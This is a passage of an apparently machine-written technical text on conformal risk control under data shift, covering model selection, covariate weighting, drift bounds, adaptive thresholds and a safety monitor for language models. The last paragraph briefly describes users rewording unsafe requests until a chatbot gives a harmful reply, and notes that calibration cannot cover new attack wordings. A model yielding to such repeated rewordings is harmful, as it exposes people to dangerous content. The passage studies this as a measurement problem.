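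The epidemic forecaster could calibrate on completed epidemics, treating each as one data point. For each epidemic, the forecaster fits the model to the first three weeks of data and records how far the predicted peak was from the actual one. Nine epidemics are enough for a finite 90% interval, but the new epidemic must be exchangeable with them, which is hard to defend for a new disease. Both approaches protect only against changes the user has thought of.

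### Comparing models by the correction they need

The calibrated width also measures how much correction a model needs. Suppose two survival models trained with different seeds both score 0.77 on the test set. At α = 0.05, model A needs a total width of 0.02 to accommodate the doctors' rule and model B needs 0.09. These widths are in the same units as the predictions, so a doctor can judge whether a rise of 0.09 in predicted survival matters.

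A developer who reruns the pipeline with new seeds can also use the widths to see how much the violations vary. The developer should test all the models on the same patients and pairs of stages, so that differences in width don't come from sampling.

Comparing models by a single width can be misleading because the width depends on which patients are in the calibration set, so a small difference between two widths may be due to chance. The ranking of models by width can also change with α. For example, model A may have rare but very large violations and need a width of 0.30 at α = 0.01, when model B needs only 0.10. Even a very inaccurate model may need no widening, so the width is useful for choosing between models only if they are similarly accurate.

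### Choosing the model with the smallest width

If a hospital compares several models, buys the one with the smallest width and keeps that width, the guarantee no longer holds. Each width was valid for its model considered separately, but the smallest is more likely to come from a calibration set that happened to miss that model's large violations.

To see the size of the effect, suppose that all the models have the same distribution of violations and that these are independent between models. The choice then has no real benefit, since no model is better than another. With 99 calibration tests and α = 0.1, each model's deployed risk has the Beta(10, 90) distribution. The smallest width belongs to the model with the highest deployed risk, so the expected risk after the choice is the average of the largest of several such draws:

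| Number of models | Expected risk of the chosen band |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 0.19 |

If the models violate the rule for the same patients, the increase is smaller.

Liang, Zhu and Barber (2024), in *Conformal prediction after data-dependent model selection*, trace the problem to a loss of symmetry. The calibration points influence which model wins, but the new point does not. Once the user has chosen a model, the new point is therefore no longer exchangeable with the others. They cite a limit on the damage by Yang and Kuchibhotla. For K models and independent data, choosing the narrowest band raises the probability of a miss above α by at most

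[√(½ ln(2K)) + 1/3 − (1 − α)/√n]/√n

For ten models and α = 0.1, the probability of a miss is at most 0.25 with 99 calibration points and at most 0.134 with 1,999. The excess over α grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K, the number of models. Aldirawi and colleagues found similar growth in the excess from choosing among many settings of one model.

Choosing a method separately for each patient can be much worse. *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets* (Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues, 2025) gives an extreme example. For each patient, one of K methods, picked at random, returns an empty set, and the others return every possible outcome. With ten methods, each misses the true outcome for 10% of patients, but a user who always takes the smallest set misses it for every patient.

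### Remedies for selection

The simplest remedy is to choose the model on one part of the data and calibrate it on the rest. The ordinary proof then applies, because the model is fixed before the calibration data are used. Splitting the data leaves fewer points for each step, and Liang and colleagues found that it can give wider intervals when data are limited. This matters little for the doctors' rule, because the hospital can use the records of any recent patients, even those whose survival is still unknown.

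The alternative is to calibrate every model more strictly. The table compares the remedies for ten models and an overall limit of 0.10:

| Remedy | Limit for each model | Model the user may deploy |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh calibration data | 0.10 | Any |
| Correction from the bound above, with 1,999 points | 0.066 | The one with the narrowest band |
| Stable random choice | 0.05 | A random one of the five narrowest |
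| Bonferroni correction | 0.01 | Any |

The Bonferroni correction works because the chosen model can miss only if at least one of the ten misses, which has probability at most 10 × 0.01 = 0.10. The random choice comes from Hegazy and colleagues. Each model misses with probability at most 0.05, and no model is chosen with probability above 0.2, whatever the widths are, so the overall probability of a miss is at most 10 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.10. Both corrections remain valid if the user chooses a model separately for each patient. The correction from the bound suits a single choice among bands of constant width, and with 99 points it would require a limit below zero.

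Liang and colleagues also offer a method that needs neither a split nor a stricter limit. It restores the symmetry by including the new point in the choice of model:

1. Take a possible outcome y for the new patient and pretend it is the true one.
2. Choose the model with the narrowest interval, using the calibration points and this pretended point together.
3. Include y in the final set if it lies inside the chosen model's interval.
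4. Repeat for every possible y.

There is a shortcut for intervals around a prediction. With 99 points and α = 0.1, each model's half-width is its 90th smallest error. Suppose the models predict days in hospital and model A has the smallest half-width, 3.1 days. Another model could have been selected if its 89th smallest error is at most 3.1, because a small error on the new patient would move that error to 90th place and make it the half-width. The final set combines the intervals of A and all such models, each with a half-width of 3.1. If A predicts 7 days and the only other such model predicts 7.5, the set runs from 3.9 to 10.6 days.

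Underspecification can widen the set because equally accurate models are the most likely to compete, and combining their intervals adds the most width for patients on whom they disagree. Liang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the set is no larger than A's interval widened on each side by the greatest disagreement between near-best models about the patient. Their proof assumes independent data and errors with a continuous distribution. The coverage guarantee needs only exchangeability, but that still excludes patients from a different population.

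### Known shifts and weighting

Suppose 80 of 100 calibration patients are under 70 and 20 are older, but the hospital that will use the model has equal numbers of each. At a certain width, four patients in each group have a loss of 1. The ordinary rule accepts this width at α = 0.1, because (8 + 1)/101 is about 0.089. In that hospital, the risk would be about 0.5 × 4/80 + 0.5 × 4/20 = 0.125.

Weighting corrects for the change. The weight w(x) is the ratio of how common patients with features x are in the new population and in the old one. Here it is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for younger patients and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for older ones. For a new patient with features x, Angelopoulos and colleagues choose the smallest λ for which

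[Σ w(Xᵢ)Lᵢ(λ) + w(x)B]/[Σ w(Xᵢ) + w(x)] ≤ α

At the width in the example, the left side is 0.130 for a younger patient and 0.146 for an older one, so both need a wider band. The expected loss in the new population is then at most α.

This result assumes covariate shift, meaning that the mix of features changes but the distribution of outcomes for any given features does not. A new treatment that improves survival would violate this assumption. The loss for the doctors' rule does not use outcomes, so the assumption holds for that rule if the tester draws stages from the same list in both places. The hospital may not need weights, since it can calibrate directly on its own patients' records.

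In practice the weights are often unknown. A user can estimate them by training a classifier to tell old records from new ones, but then the guarantee no longer holds exactly. Aldirawi and colleagues show that, at any fixed setting, the weighted estimate of the risk is off by at most B times the average absolute error in the weights. Even if the weights are known, when the loss is not monotone, the correction for choosing among many settings grows in proportion to the largest weight. With 10,000 points and 100 settings, the correction rises from 0.018 without weighting to 0.089 if the largest weight is 5.

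Weighting also requires that any case that can occur in the new population could have occurred in the old one. For example, reweighting counts from the first three weeks of an epidemic gives no information about its peak.

### Gradual drift

If the data change slowly in an unknown way, a user can limit the damage by giving recent records more weight. Farinhas, Zerva and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control*, use weights wᵢ between 0 and 1, chosen in advance, and take the smallest λ for which

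[Σ wᵢLᵢ(λ) + B]/[Σ wᵢ + 1] ≤ α

For losses between 0 and B, they prove that the expected loss is at most

α + B Σ wᵢdᵢ/(Σ wⱼ + 1)

Here dᵢ is the total variation distance between the joint distributions of the data before and after record i and the new point are swapped. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If the data are exchangeable, every dᵢ is zero and the usual guarantee holds. If the records are independent, dᵢ is at most twice the total variation distance between the distributions of record i and the new point.

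For the ordinary rule, Angelopoulos and colleagues had proved a cruder bound that adds up the distances instead of averaging them. If each of 1,000 independent records is at distance 0.001 from the new point, the cruder bound allows an excess of 1, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1. The bound of Farinhas and colleagues allows about 0.002, even with equal weights.

The choice of weights matters more when old records are much less relevant than new ones. Suppose there are 2,000 independent records and the distribution moves by at most 0.0001 from one record to the next. With equal weights, the expected loss could exceed α by up to 0.2. If each record has 0.99 times the weight of the one after it, the possible excess falls to about 0.02. But the weights then add up to only 99, so the method is about as conservative as one with 99 calibration points and can't support a limit below 0.01.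 Farinhas and colleagues derive this exponential pattern by balancing a small excess against spreading the weight over many records.

The bound shows which weights would help if the drift were of a certain size, but the user generally can't measure the drift, so the bound does not give a definite limit on the loss. A sudden change, such as a new type of scanner, can make all the old records irrelevant.

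### Updating the threshold from feedback

Another option is to adjust the threshold as results come in. Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed this in 2021 under the name adaptive conformal inference. For a chatbot that answers only when its confidence is above λ, the update after each question is

new λ = old λ + γ(loss − α)

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.01, a wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009, and a correct or withheld answer lowers it by 0.001. The threshold stops drifting when one question in ten leads to a wrong answer. Adding up all the updates over T questions gives

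average loss = α + (final λ − first λ)/(γT)

If the threshold has moved by at most 1 after 10,000 questions, the average loss is within 0.01 of α. This follows from simple arithmetic and holds for any sequence of questions, even one chosen by an opponent. But the bound limits only the long-run average, so the system can make many errors in a row after a sudden change, before the threshold adjusts. The average is also over all questions, as in conformal abstention, so the bound does not limit the error rate among the answers given.

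### Sixteen transfers to new data

Kotte tested fixed and updated thresholds on language models that were moved to a new dataset without recalibration. Some models were calibrated on finding names in news text, then tested on finding them in other kinds of text, including noisy text written by internet users. Others were moved from one set of trivia questions to a harder set. The risk limit was 10% among the answers given.

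Fixed thresholds missed the target on 14 of 16 transfers. Updated thresholds also missed it on 14 transfers at each of seven step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. The few runs that met the target withheld nearly all their outputs. The target was very hard to meet because the models' average risk on the new data was between 0.40 and 0.84. By Kotte's lower bound, even a model with perfect confidence scores would have had to withhold between 33% and 82% of its outputs.

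Updating worked better for milder changes. When Kotte split the data by publication date or source document, fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 configurations and updated thresholds missed it in one. The results for updated thresholds are less certain because the update formula in the paper has the wrong sign. As printed, it lowers the threshold after errors, which makes the system answer more often. Elsewhere Kotte describes the method as withholding more answers when risk is high, so the mistake may be only in the printed formula.

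Kotte then tried a monitor that releases answers only while it has enough evidence that they are safe. It relies on a betting test, which works roughly as follows for yes-or-no errors:

1. Start with a stake of 1 for each threshold.
2. After each correct answer above the threshold, multiply the stake by 1.05. After each wrong one, multiply it by 0.55.
3. Treat the threshold as safe once the stake reaches 10.

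The factors here come from α = 0.1 and a fixed bet of one half. If the error rate is 10% or more, the stake does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 10 is at most 1/10. A threshold therefore needs at least 48 correct answers in a row, and each error cancels about 12 correct answers.

The monitor had no violations on the 16 transfers, probably because it withheld almost all outputs. According to the paper's abstract, it certified none of the transfers. On easier data, where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97% of outputs. The easier data included a task of finding names in news text, with the limit relaxed to 40%.

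Unlike many deployed systems, the monitor receives the correct answer for every input, even when it withholds the model's answer. Kotte proves that if a system gets feedback only on the answers it releases, and the data may change in any way, no method that ever answers can guarantee the limit. Intuitively, the system gets no information while it withholds answers, so the data can change just before it starts answering again. Feedback on every input is expensive, and a person who already knows the correct answer has little use for the model's. The monitor is therefore most practical when correct answers arrive later or a cheap automatic check exists.

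### Retrained models and users who adapt

A vendor's update can invalidate a band even if the patients stay the same. If the vendor replaces model A with model B, the test score remains 0.77, but B needs a band width of 0.09 and the hospital still uses A's width of 0.02. The hospital has to recalibrate after every update, using records that the vendor did not train on.

The same calibration records can be used again if the vendor never sees the results. If the vendor keeps retraining until the width on these records is small, the selection problem returns and is harder to correct. The Bonferroni correction assumes a list of models fixed in advance, but here each new model depends on how earlier ones performed on the calibration data. Fresh records are then needed to restore the ordinary guarantee.

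Users can also change their behaviour in response to the system. Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful reply to 2% of unsafe requests, and a user tries up to ten wordings of a request, stopping if one succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the probability of a harmful reply is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. A developer can calibrate on whole conversations, with a loss of 1 if any reply is harmful, but the users in the calibration data must be as persistent as the real ones. The worst-case loss of Angelopoulos and colleagues can cover a fixed list of rewordings, but not new ones that attackers invent after release.
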